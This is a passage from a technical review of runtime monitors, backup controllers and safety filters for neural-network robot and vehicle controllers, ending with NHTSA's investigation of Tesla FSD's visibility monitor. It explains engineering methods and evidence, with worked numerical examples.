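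Huang and colleagues measured the delay from the start of the failure. It averaged 0.98 seconds for the wrist camera and varied widely. The simulated tasks ran at about a fifth of real speed, which makes their delays hard to interpret. On the physical robot, average delays ranged from 0.07 seconds, when the gripper lost hold of the tissue, to 1.7 seconds, when the camera froze. An object falls 10 centimetres in 0.14 seconds, so in many cases an alarm cannot prevent the robot from dropping the needle but can stop it from continuing without it. A car moving at 15 metres per second would travel 210 metres before an alarm with a 14-second delay.

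Some detectors work over many runs instead of within one. Luo and colleagues look for gradual changes, such as a sensor that slowly degrades. They train a network to guess which of two images is the more recent, one from the original data and one from the latest run. If nothing has changed, the network can do no better than a coin toss. After $n$ guesses, $S_n$ of them correct, they compute

$$M_n=\frac{e^{S_n}}{\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12 e\right)^n}.$$

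A correct guess multiplies $M_n$ by about 1.46 and a wrong one by about 0.54. If nothing changes, the probability that $M_n$ ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, so the monitor raises the alarm when $M_n$ reaches 100. Reaching that threshold takes at least 13 correct guesses.

A flight-simulator experiment applied this method to an aircraft that taxied along a runway using a camera. A neural network estimated the distance from the centre line, and a conventional controller steered. The network had been trained on morning images, and the aircraft consistently failed to stay on the runway after about 6:20 p.m. The method raised its alarm at 5:12 p.m. on average, 68 minutes before that. An older method raised its alarm at 7:25 p.m., over an hour too late.

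The detector was less helpful when Luo and colleagues tilted the camera. It never missed the change, but it needed about 22 runs on average to detect it, and the aircraft failed consistently under this condition. The first aircraft would have left the runway long before the alarm. In a large fleet, the warning could still protect later aircraft if the whole fleet had the same fault. Luo and colleagues say their method is not meant for sudden events within a run.

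### Would these detectors work after reinforcement learning?

The evaluations of Sentinel, FAIL-Detect, SAFE, FIPER and the surgical detector all used controllers trained by imitation. Römer and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work but expect FIPER to transfer well, since it needs only the controller's internal representation of its observations and some successful runs. This is plausible for FIPER's observation score, which uses random network distillation, a method originally developed to make reinforcement learning agents explore unfamiliar states.

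A simulator can supply thousands of successful runs, enough to calibrate a monitor with a very low bound on its false-alarm rate. But that bound would hold only in the simulator, and a real robot that works well might set off the alarm constantly, so engineers would still have to calibrate on the real machine.

The action scores may not work at all for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Many of these controllers, especially for walking, choose one action at a time, so there are no overlapping plans to compare. During training they add random noise to their actions, often with the same spread in every situation. Engineers usually turn this noise off in use, which makes the entropy zero whether or not the robot is about to fall. Engineers could instead train several controllers and measure how much they disagree. In the surgical tests, a score based on disagreement among three imitation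 controllers caught 32.2% of failures with 2.5% false alarms.

Reinforcement learning produces many failed runs during training, which might help train a classifier like the one in *SAFE*. But early failures may be a poor guide to later ones. A half-trained robot may fall over in ways it never will once trained, when it may instead fail by exploiting a simulator error or pursuing the wrong goal. Its movements can then be smooth and its internal activity much the same as in a run that earned full reward.

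Failure is also harder to define for a walking robot than for a robot arm that has to put a block in a box before a time limit, because walking has no comparable end point. Römer and colleagues suggest that a walking robot fails when its speed differs from the commanded speed by more than some tolerance. With this definition, engineers could also monitor the speed directly.

A direct test would run the same detectors on controllers that differ only in their training. Liu, Gao and colleagues trained two versions of OpenVLA, one by imitation and one by reinforcement learning, that would suit this test well because both attempt the same task under the same 15 changes. The detectors would need separate calibration for each version. If the version trained by reinforcement learning failed less often but more confidently, the action scores would catch a smaller share of its failures.

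## Experiments on backup controllers and recovery: what happens after an alarm

In most experiments on failure detectors, researchers counted the alarms but did not test a response to them. Even a perfect alarm does not help if the brakes are too weak or the robot has no safe way to stop. The oldest response is to hand control to a simpler backup controller that engineers trust. A safety filter can instead correct the network's command while the network stays in charge. Some newer systems try to return the robot to a situation that the network can handle.

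### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* described the Simplex architecture, in which an untrusted controller operates a machine while a monitor checks the machine's state. If the monitor raises an alarm, a switch gives control to a trusted backup. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but not the untrusted controller. The backup can be bad at the task as long as it is safe. A car's backup, for example, might only be able to brake in a straight line.

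The switch has to happen while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a neural network is driving a car at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup can brake at 6 metres per second squared. The monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, during which the car travels 2 metres. The network may therefore keep control for another step only if the distance $d$ to the obstacle satisfies

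$$d\ge\frac{v^2}{2a}+v\tau=\frac{20^2}{2\times 6}+20\times 0.1\approx 35.3\text{ metres},$$

where $v$ is the speed, $a$ the braking and $\tau$ the time between checks. If braking starts only 31 metres from the obstacle, the car hits it at about 5 metres per second.

The formula assumes that the car keeps a constant speed until the next check, but an untrusted network might accelerate it. If the car can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the limit rises to about 36.4 metres.

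The recoverable set is the set of states from which the backup controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows why a monitor has to use this set. A common design predicts where the untrusted controller will take the machine and switches to the backup if the predicted path is unsafe. If a car is 30 metres from an obstacle and its brakes can no longer prevent a crash, a monitor that looks one step ahead still leaves the network in control, because the car will not hit anything in the next step. Looking further ahead helps, but any fixed lookahead is too short for some machines.

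Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a theorem prover to establish the conditions under which a Simplex system for unmanned aircraft stays safe. The aircraft must start in a safe state and remain safe while the untrusted controller is in charge. Whenever the monitor trips, the aircraft must be in a state that the backup can handle, and the backup must then keep the aircraft safe for as long as it runs.

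The proof treats the untrusted controller as a black box, so the size of the network doesn't matter. This avoids the main obstacle to the closed-loop proofs discussed earlier. Engineers still need a limit on what the network can make the aircraft do, such as a maximum speed.

In one of their examples, two drones fly towards each other, and the backup avoids a collision by moving one of them sideways while it continues forward. Suppose each flies at 10 metres per second, they must stay 20 metres apart, and the backup can accelerate sideways at 2 metres per second squared. Moving 20 metres to the side takes $\sqrt{2\times 20/2}\approx 4.5$ seconds, in which the drones close about 89 metres. The required separation adds 20 metres and a 0.1-second delay between checks adds 2 metres, so the manoeuvre has to start when they are about 111 metres apart. Once the drones have passed each other, the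 untrusted controller can take over again.

Slagel and colleagues note that the standards body ASTM and NASA have published guidance on run-time assurance, which pairs an untrusted controller with a monitor and a trusted way to override it. Under F3269, ASTM's standard for aircraft, designers should contain an untrusted "complex function" with a monitor and one or more recovery functions that they can assure by conventional means. Designers still have to work out limits, such as the 35.3 metres, separately for each machine.

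### Safety filters

A safety filter changes an unsafe command as little as needed. It uses a barrier function $\mathcal{B}$, the kind of safety certificate described earlier. At each control step, the filter takes the network's command $u_{\text{net}}$ and solves a small optimisation problem:

$$u_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_{u}\|u-u_{\text{net}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{d\mathcal{B}}{dt}(x,u)+\alpha\,\mathcal{B}(x)\ge 0.$$

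The positive number $\alpha$ sets how quickly the machine may approach the boundary of the safe set. If the network's command already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a small robot can set its velocity directly and is half a metre from a wall. Let $\mathcal{B}$ be its distance from the wall and $\alpha$ be 1 per second. The condition then limits its speed towards the wall to 0.5 metres per second. If the network outputs a velocity of 0.8 metres per second towards the wall and 0.4 along it, the filter reduces the 0.8 to 0.5 and keeps the 0.4. At 10 centimetres from the wall, the limit is 0.1 metres per second.

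A car needs a different barrier function because it cannot change its speed instantly. One choice is

$$\mathcal{B}=\sqrt{2ad}-v,$$

the highest speed from which the car could still stop before the obstacle, minus its actual speed. With the figures from the braking example, it reaches zero at 33.3 metres. The filter also needs a margin for the delay between control steps, as the Simplex monitor does.

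Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) note in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* that filters intervene more smoothly than switches. A switching design carries out a planned safety manoeuvre and then returns control. A latched design keeps the backup in charge longer, until the machine meets a stated condition.

### What both designs need

A Simplex switch and a safety filter both need a model of the machine. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the 35.3-metre limit is far too short. The car may hit the obstacle at about 14 metres per second, even though the monitor and the backup worked as designed.

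They also need a safe set that engineers can define using quantities the sensors can measure. For the car, distance and speed are enough. For a robot hand holding a wet glass, the safe set depends on friction and grip force at each finger, and the robot may have no sensor for either.

The sensors have to work too. If the radar overestimates the distance by 5 metres, the car can hit the obstacle at up to about 8 metres per second. A monitor that uses the same camera as the network is especially weak, because fog or a dirty lens can cause errors in both at once.

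### A spacecraft inspection flown by drones

*Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) tested a safety filter on drones that stood in for a spacecraft. The task was to fly around another spacecraft and view 99 points on its surface. The controller was a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units. Its reinforcement learning training rewarded viewing points and saving fuel but did not enforce any safety rules.

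The filter enforced several barrier conditions at once. The spacecraft had to stay at least 10 metres from the centre of the other spacecraft, remain within 1,000 metres of it, and slow down as it approached. At 50 metres, the collision condition alone would allow an approach at 2.5 metres per second, but the extra speed limit was 0.3 metres per second.

In one pair of runs, the same network controlled the spacecraft with and without the filter. With the filter, the spacecraft flew a slightly smaller orbit and did not view all the points, because the filter frequently intervened to enforce the speed limits. It also used less fuel. A network trained with the speed limits might have found a better route within them, but the experiment did not test this.

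To test the collision condition, Dunlap and colleagues replaced the network with a conventional controller that steered towards the other spacecraft. At first the filter received only simulated positions. The simulated spacecraft stopped at the 10-metre limit, but the drone imitating it drifted across. When the filter received the drone's measured position instead, both the simulated spacecraft and the drone crossed the limit. They stayed close to it, because the barrier condition pushes a machine back once $\mathcal{B}$ becomes negative. The mathematical guarantee against crossing holds only with an accurate model and exact measurements. Dunlap and colleagues suggest barrier functions that allow for disturbances.

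When the network received measured positions, its thrust commands became jittery, and after one orbit the drone headed for the laboratory wall. A separate filter that protected the drones and the room took over and prevented a crash. The same thing happened with the spacecraft filter switched on, because none of its conditions covered walls.

The experiment had only nine runs, too few to establish a failure rate. It showed that a filter can prevent a head-on collision but still allow a small violation, and that it gives no protection from hazards its designers left out.

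### The X-62A fighter

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test experimental flight controls. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), AI agents piloted it on 12 test flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. The US defence research agency DARPA (2023) names four developers whose algorithms flew the aircraft in its programme, and says a safety pilot was on board to take over if necessary.

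The aircraft already had a system of "safety trips", which engineers had proven in the late 1990s. According to The Air Current, the system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told the publication that a recovery can be disconcerting because things seem to get worse before they slowly improve. He also said the trips kept the risk of each test no higher than that of normal F-16 flying.

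This is the Simplex idea with an extra layer. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the aircraft confines experiments to a smaller range of flight conditions than an F-16 can handle. That margin gives the safety pilot room to recover, just as the 35.3 metres gave the car room to brake.

The X-62A later flew mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the AI. This is encouraging, but it excludes disengagements by the automatic trips, and we can't judge how much the flights depended on those trips without knowing how often they occurred.

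*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flights of a barrier-function filter on the X-62A from 9 to 20 September 2024, with a human pilot at the controls. The system blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. It succeeded at all 14 test points, including some where the pilot deliberately tried to break the safety limits. This is a demanding test, but a neural network may produce command sequences that no pilot would try.

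*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a similar filter with a network trained by reinforcement learning, in a simulation of the X-62A. After engineers tuned the filter, the simulated aircraft stayed within its limits. These tests covered AI control and the filter separately in flight, and a neural controller combined with a similar filter in simulation.

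### TaxiNet

TaxiNet, like the network in Luo and colleagues' taxiing experiment, estimates an aircraft's position from camera images and leaves the steering to a conventional controller. Darren Cofer and colleagues added run-time assurance to TaxiNet in 2020, and in 2022 they reported a flight test of a collision-avoidance network with the same kind of protection. Miller and colleagues cite both as examples of run-time assurance in aircraft.

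Verifying the steering controller is not enough to make such an aircraft safe. If the network estimates that the aircraft is 3 metres left of its true position, a correct controller will steer it 3 metres too far right. A monitor that relies on the same estimate will miss the error, so the monitor needs an independent position measurement, such as satellite navigation.

A backup is easier to design for a taxiing aircraft than for a fighter in flight, since a taxiing aircraft can usually stop. At 10 metres per second, with gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared, it stops in 25 metres. But stopping may be dangerous on a runway where another aircraft is about to land.

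### When stopping is not enough

Many proposed systems have the network abstain from making a decision when the data is unfamiliar. Lin and Lee object that this leads to inaction, which is a poor outcome if no person is there to help, and argue that systems should try to recover instead. In tests on simulated cars, their monitor, which predicts safety violations, raised most of the necessary alarms in time, even under distribution shift.

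This argument is strong for a delivery drone, which cannot simply switch itself off in the air. It is less relevant to a Simplex system with a good backup, because the backup keeps controlling the machine after the network stops.

Lin and Lee describe a recovery method in which a program trained by reinforcement learning applies a series of changes to an unfamiliar image, such as removing noise or adjusting the contrast, until it looks more like the training data. The method partly restored the accuracy of image classifiers under changes such as bad weather, but Lin and Lee do not report a test in which it helped to control a machine. In fog, adjusting the contrast might make a faint lane marking visible again, but it can't reveal a pedestrian the camera did not capture.

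### Going back to a safe point

For a robot arm, a failed attempt often does no lasting damage, and the simplest recovery is to go back a few steps and try again. *Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for controllers trained by imitation.

1. Before use, a vision-language model watches the demonstration videos and marks moments from which the robot could safely resume, such as just after a successful grasp. The system stores the controller's internal description of these moments as checkpoints.
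2. During a run, the system compares the current scene with the checkpoints and keeps track of which one the robot most recently passed.
3. At each step it compares the controller's new plan with the plan from one step earlier. It raises an alarm if they differ by more than a threshold set from ten successful runs.
4. After an alarm, the arm returns to its recorded position at the checkpoint. The system deletes the old plan, and the controller starts again from there.

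The method needs no additional training and no failed runs. If someone undoes part of the task, for example by reopening a drawer, the scene may again resemble an earlier checkpoint, and the system can return to that checkpoint instead of the latest one.

Zheng and colleagues tested the system on six tasks with two real robot arms, with 20 runs per condition. In the disturbed runs, a person interfered until part of the task had visibly failed. The table gives success rates in per cent.

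| Task | Undisturbed, controller alone | Undisturbed, with Rewind-IL | Disturbed, controller alone | Disturbed, with Rewind-IL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and box | 80 | 90 | 15 | 85 |
| Pencil and notebook | 70 | 85 | 25 | 80 |
| Box and wrench | 65 | 75 | 15 | 80 |
| Drawers and hammer | 55 | 75 | 20 | 75 |
| Toolbox and knife | 70 | 90 | 15 | 85 |
| Folding a towel | 60 | 65 | 20 | 55 |
| Average | 66.7 | 80.0 | 18.3 | 76.7 |

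With only 20 runs per task, an improvement from 80% to 90% means two more successes. There is little doubt about the overall effect in the disturbed runs, where total successes rose from 22 to 92 out of 120.

Success depended more on where the arm returned to than on which detector was used. When Zheng and colleagues replaced their own detector with FAIL-Detect, the robot still succeeded in 67.5% of disturbed runs. They also tried keeping their detector but moving the arm back only until the alarm signal cleared. This left the arm on the same path that had led to the failure, and success fell to 20.8%, hardly better than with no recovery.

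The disturbance test suits this method well, because the person stopped interfering once the robot had failed, so the second attempt took place under normal conditions. If a crooked camera had caused the failure, it would still be crooked on the next attempt, and the robot might keep returning to the checkpoint and failing again. Rewinding works best for occasional slips and for errors the controller itself has accumulated.

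The method also moves the arm back without restoring the rest of the scene, so it cannot undo a coffee spill, for example. Zheng and colleagues leave checking the scene before recovery to future work. The direct return needs a clear path, which their tasks provided. In a cluttered space, they suggest retracing the arm's recent movements or using a motion planner.

Towel folding improved least. Cloth can move in many ways, so the controller's plans change a lot even in good runs, and the detector caught only half of the failures. Like Sentinel's comparison of plans, the detector could also miss a robot that consistently pursues the wrong goal.

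### Controllers that repair themselves

Going back does not help if a sensor has gone wrong. In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026) instead let the controller keep learning during operation. They train several networks to do the same task, each on a different random subset of the sensor readings. If one sensor fails, the networks that never used it still produce sensible commands.

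Each network outputs a command and a variance, which is large when the network is uncertain. The system combines the outputs one after another. For two networks with commands $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, the combined command is

$$\bar\mu=\mu_1+k\,(\mu_2-\mu_1),\qquad k=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}.$$

Suppose a network with a healthy sensor outputs a joint angle of 10 degrees with a variance of 1, and a network with a faulty sensor outputs 30 degrees with a variance of 9. Then $k$ is 0.1 and the combined command is 12 degrees, whereas a plain average would be 20. After every step, the system adjusts each network towards the combined command, using it as a training label, so no expert has to supply the right answer.

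The method depends on faulty networks having a high variance. If the faulty network also had a variance of 1, the combined command would be 20 degrees, and the system would train the healthy network towards that wrong command. Uncertainty was a poor sign of failure in Huang and colleagues' surgical tests, which is a reason for caution about this method.

Lemmel and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking robots. They shifted the reading of one joint sensor on a four-legged robot, and it could no longer walk. Over 100 practice runs, controllers whose networks each used about 50% or 70% of the readings recovered nearly their original performance, but those whose networks used all the readings did not recover. No controller recovered with learning switched off. When a joint sensor failed completely, the robot recovered only partly. In another test, learning helped a two-legged runner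 with increasingly noisy sensors travel further before it collapsed.

The controllers adjust at every step, but recovery from the sensor shift still took many runs. A real robot could damage itself long before it relearned to walk, so it would need a safe way to stop. The experiments didn't include tests with simultaneous sensor faults or on a physical robot.

If a network keeps learning after release and its weights change at every step, earlier tests and proofs no longer cover it. A Simplex system could still contain it, because the system's safety guarantee does not depend on the network's weights.

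### What protection costs

A cautious monitor can leave the backup in control most of the time. Miller and colleagues measured this in simulation, using conventional controllers as both the untrusted controller and the backup. They compared a standard method, which calculates all the states the machine might reach, with a switch trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of time the untrusted controller was in control, averaged over 100 random versions of each scenario.

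| Scenario | Standard method | Learned switch |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another at a safe distance | 19.5% | 65.3% |
| Vehicle following a turning leader | 7.4% | 56.6% |
| The same, with an obstacle | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| Aircraft following another among obstacles | 48.1% | 89.0% |
| Four vehicles following a leader | 53.8% | 46.8% |

An untrusted controller that runs only 7.4% of the time is of little use. The learned switch often used it much more, and neither method violated safety in these runs. In a separate car-following test, however, the standard method violated safety in one of three versions, even though it was cautious most of the time.

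Miller and colleagues prove that with a large enough penalty for unsafe states, the best switching rule is safe whenever a safe rule exists. But training may not find that rule, and a hundred runs without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to about 3%. The learned switch is also a neural network, so it lacks much of the simplicity that made the Simplex monitor trustworthy.

A needless takeover wastes time and can cause an accident. In the earlier example, a detector catches 90 of 100 failures in 100,000 runs and raises 4,995 false alarms. Suppose the backup rescues half of the failing runs it takes over, but causes a failure in 1% of the needless takeovers, perhaps because the robot drops what it is holding. The backup would prevent 45 failures and cause about 50. It has to be extremely reliable in ordinary situations, since most takeovers happen there.

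Rewinding could make false alarms less disruptive, because the robot may lose only the time it takes to return and try again. But the return movement can also go wrong, especially near people or fragile objects.

Dexterous manipulation is the hardest case, because no simple action is safe throughout the task. For example, a surgical robot pulling a needle through tissue keeps the tissue under tension if it freezes, may lose the needle if it opens the gripper, and may tear the tissue if it pulls back. The right response depends on the positions of the needle and tissue, and choosing it may require a controller nearly as capable as the one that just failed.

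Engineers can still protect part of such a task by using a filter to limit the arm's speed and force or keep it out of a forbidden region. These limits depend on quantities the robot can measure, and they may prevent the worst injuries. They do not ensure that the robot keeps hold of the needle or finishes the stitch, so a person may still have to take over.

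## Deployed systems: crash investigations and operating records

In most cars that can steer themselves, the driver is the backup controller. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras alone, and the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. The cars have a runtime monitor, the degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating crashes in such conditions since 2024.

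Crash investigations and operating records cover a monitor in ordinary use, in millions of cars with untrained drivers. No laboratory experiment can reproduce these conditions. But the crashes were not controlled experiments, and much of the data is confidential.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

One of the crashes killed a pedestrian on Interstate 17 in Arizona in November 2023. According to the state police account quoted in AZ Bike Law's *NHTSA’s investigation into Tesla “full self-driving” has link to Arizona*, two vehicles had collided and were blocking the left lane. A Toyota stopped, and two people got out to help with traffic control. A Tesla Model Y then hit the Toyota and one of the two, a 71-year-old woman. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that sun glare had also caused the earlier collision.

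Tesla reported this crash to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) records that the agency opened an investigation into four crashes in October 2024. In March 2026 the agency moved the case to a more detailed stage called an engineering analysis. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and the investigation covered about 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes an engineering analysis as the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall.

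In 2024, NHTSA described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility, which could mean anything from late braking to a missing alert. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the problem as the degradation detection system failing to detect the impairment and warn the driver, so the investigation is now mainly about that monitor.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes of this kind, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The controller and its monitor, which rely on the same cameras, therefore failed at the same time. NHTSA is concerned about both the original monitor and the updated one, and plans to analyse six more recent incidents.

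Tesla's analysis is that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla has also tried to reduce the impairment itself. NHTSA notes that in April 2025 the company announced a "direct photon-counting" method of processing camera data, which it said eliminates the effect of glare. Transport Topics reports that a year later Tesla executives said the company had changed the cameras on older vehicles and was still working with NHTSA. Tesla settled a lawsuit over the Arizona crash on undisclosed terms.

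NHTSA's documents refer to an "alleged defect", and none of them formally finds one.

### Why crash files cannot give a detection rate

The crash files leave out most of the monitor's successes, because when a warning succeeds there is usually no crash to investigate. The missing and late alerts therefore don't show that the monitor rarely works.

Suppose glare blinds the cameras of 10,000 cars, and each car will crash unless the monitor warns its driver in time to take over. If the monitor warns 99% of the drivers in time, 100 cars crash. If it warns only 10%, 9,000 crash. In both cases the alert was missing or late in every crash, so an investigator who reads only the crash files sees the same pattern.

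The files show that the visibility monitor can miss conditions that drivers commonly meet, such as sun glare, even though it was built to detect them. This is harder to excuse than missing a rare optical effect.

Tesla's figure of three in nine is also hard to interpret. The company did the analysis itself and claimed only that the update "may have affected" three of the crashes, not that it would have prevented them. Even if the nine were a random sample of all such crashes, the true share could be anywhere between about 7% and 70%. They are not a random sample, and the fatal crash appears to have prompted the update, which should do better on crashes its engineers had in mind than on new ones.

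### How much warning a driver needs

In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, the agency asks Tesla for the delays at each stage of a warning:

1. from the moment fog, glare or dust comes into view until the system recognises it;
2. from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged;
3. from the first detection until the driver gets an alert;
4. from the alert until the system disengages.

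NHTSA also wants to know whether the car brakes or steers before it hands over, and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

The longer a driver takes to respond, the earlier the alert has to come, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, about 67 miles per hour, towards a stationary vehicle. If the driver takes 2 seconds to understand the alert and start braking, the car travels 60 metres before it begins to slow. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 64 metres. The alert therefore has to come at least 124 metres before the obstacle, or about four seconds before the car would reach it without braking. A driver who takes 5 seconds, perhaps because they are looking at a phone, needs the alert about seven seconds ahead.

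An alert one second before impact comes too late for either driver to touch the brake. In fog that hides everything beyond 100 metres, an alert at this speed would be too late even if it came as soon as the obstacle was visible. The monitor has to respond to the fog itself, while the road still looks empty, and the car or the driver then has to slow down.

### The driver as backup

Engineers can't verify a driver the way they verify the backup controller in a Simplex system, because a driver's reaction time depends on tiredness, distraction and what the driver believes the car can do. NHTSA says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they were responsible for intervening. It asks Tesla where drivers may put their hands, what else they may do while FSD is engaged, and what research the company has on drivers' reaction times.

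The X-62A fighter also had a human backup, but he was a trained test pilot, and the aircraft was already stable when the automatic trips gave him control.

Glare can blind the driver as well as the cameras. The Arizona police attributed the fatal crash to the sun being in the Tesla driver's eyes. An earlier alert might still have helped, because a driver who can't see can at least slow down. But on that stretch of road, the human backup had much the same weakness as the controller. The earlier collision there also makes it hard to say that an unassisted driver would have done better.

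Drivers become worse backups when a system works well most of the time, an effect known as automation complacency. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* discusses this effect in connection with a crash in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026. A Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but they have not confirmed that it was active. If his account is true, the car's attention monitoring also failed to get him to take over.

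The car needs one monitor for the road and another for the driver, each with its own threshold. The release notes for FSD version 15, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), list two changes to the attention monitoring. It works more often when the driver wears a hat or sunglasses, and it is less strict in the faster driving profiles. The first change should catch more inattentive drivers, but the second will presumably catch fewer at the speeds where they have the least time to react.

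What drivers have heard about the car also affects how closely they supervise it. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including a claim that FSD can drive in "whiteout conditions", and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. A driver who believes that claim has little reason to pay closer attention when it starts to snow.

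### False alarms and a quieter alert

In its July letter, NHTSA names two versions of the visibility monitor, the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker. For each, it asks for the alarm threshold and the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, missed detections and cases where the monitor correctly raised no alarm. NHTSA could use these counts to calculate the detection and false-alarm rates that researchers report for robot monitors. It also asks how many of the training and test examples contain fog, glare or airborne dust. If a test set had a thousand foggy scenes and three dusty ones, a 95% detection rate would be almost no evidence of how well the monitor works in dust.

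Another request concerns updates since April 2023 that were meant to stop cars from braking or slowing down when they wrongly detected poor visibility. NHTSA asks whether these updates changed the number of missed detections, which usually rises as false alarms fall. Both errors can injure people, since a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind.

Stopping altogether on a freeway is even riskier. Electrek documented two fatal crashes from October 2025 in which another vehicle rear-ended a Tesla Model 3 that was stationary in a freeway lane with driver assistance engaged. The public reports give no reason for either stop, so these crashes are not evidence of a false alarm. They do illustrate the danger of stopping in a freeway lane, and a monitor used there needs a better response.

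In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers. A driver looking at a phone may hear a chime but is unlikely to notice a yellow message. But drivers who often hear a chime for no good reason may learn to ignore it. Without Tesla's data, it isn't possible to say which effect was larger. The change could alter the number of crashes even if the detector behind the alert stayed the same.

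### A second sensor

Tesla introduced the degradation detection system in 2021, when it began to remove radar from its cars. Tesla had previously submitted an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" to NHTSA, and the agency now wants the records behind it. NHTSA says the document appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek says the document almost certainly contains evidence that radar detects things cameras miss, but it is guessing from the title.

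Musk defended the decision in messages to Electrek's editor, saying that the radar available at the time added more noise than information, so cameras alone would be safer. He accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone.

His argument is about driving, but a sensor that makes driving worse could still be useful for monitoring. A radar that isn't used for steering can still raise an alarm when it detects a vehicle that the cameras have missed, and fog and glare affect it far less than they affect cameras. It would also raise false alarms, because ordinary car radars have trouble telling a stopped car from a road sign or a bridge. The published documents don't show how many of the nine crashes such a radar would have prevented.

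### No denominator, and an incomplete numerator

Nine crashes could be many or few, depending on how far the cars drove. US manufacturers have to report certain crashes to NHTSA, but not the distance their cars travel with driver assistance engaged. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticise this gap in a letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Without the mileage, nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate or apply the rule of three.

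Tesla claimed, in a statement that NHTSA collected, that its cars worldwide cover half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. That is roughly 206 million miles a day, but the figure combines FSD and manual driving. NHTSA has now asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024. Even those figures would be too broad for judging the monitor, because that requires the miles driven in glare, fog or dust. If only one mile in 200 is driven in such conditions, the rate of crashes in them is 200 times the rate calculated from total mileage.

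The count of crashes may be too low as well. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. The senators add that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have transmitted the data.

Crash counts also depend on the time window. According to the senators, Tesla counts a crash as an FSD crash in its published statistics only if the system was active within five seconds before impact. NHTSA uses 30 seconds in its reporting rule and 15 in its July letter. Tesla would therefore leave out a crash in which FSD handed over control six seconds before impact, which makes its statistics poorly suited to studying late handovers.

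The senators also dispute Tesla's claims that FSD is far safer than human driving. Tesla compared crashes that set off an airbag in its own cars with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader category. It also compared its fairly new cars with the average American car, which is much older. These objections are sound, although the senators are critics of the company and rely heavily on a Reuters investigation. The objections undermine Tesla's comparison but don't show that FSD is more dangerous than a human driver.

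Outsiders can't check much of this. Tesla redacts the narrative, the software version and whether the road was one the system was approved for in 99.9% of its crash reports, according to Electrek. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes those crashes using federal records with similar gaps. The records show that one of Tesla's two driver-assistance systems was engaged, which is not enough to tell whether a monitor failed.

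Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026, and no public copy is known. They may well stay confidential. InsideEVs reported that in an earlier investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, the company requested confidential treatment for its entire submission. Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that when NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions about the Cybercab, the public version of the reply contained no information. The regulator can still use confidential answers, but other engineers cannot learn from them.

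### Which versions learned from human driving

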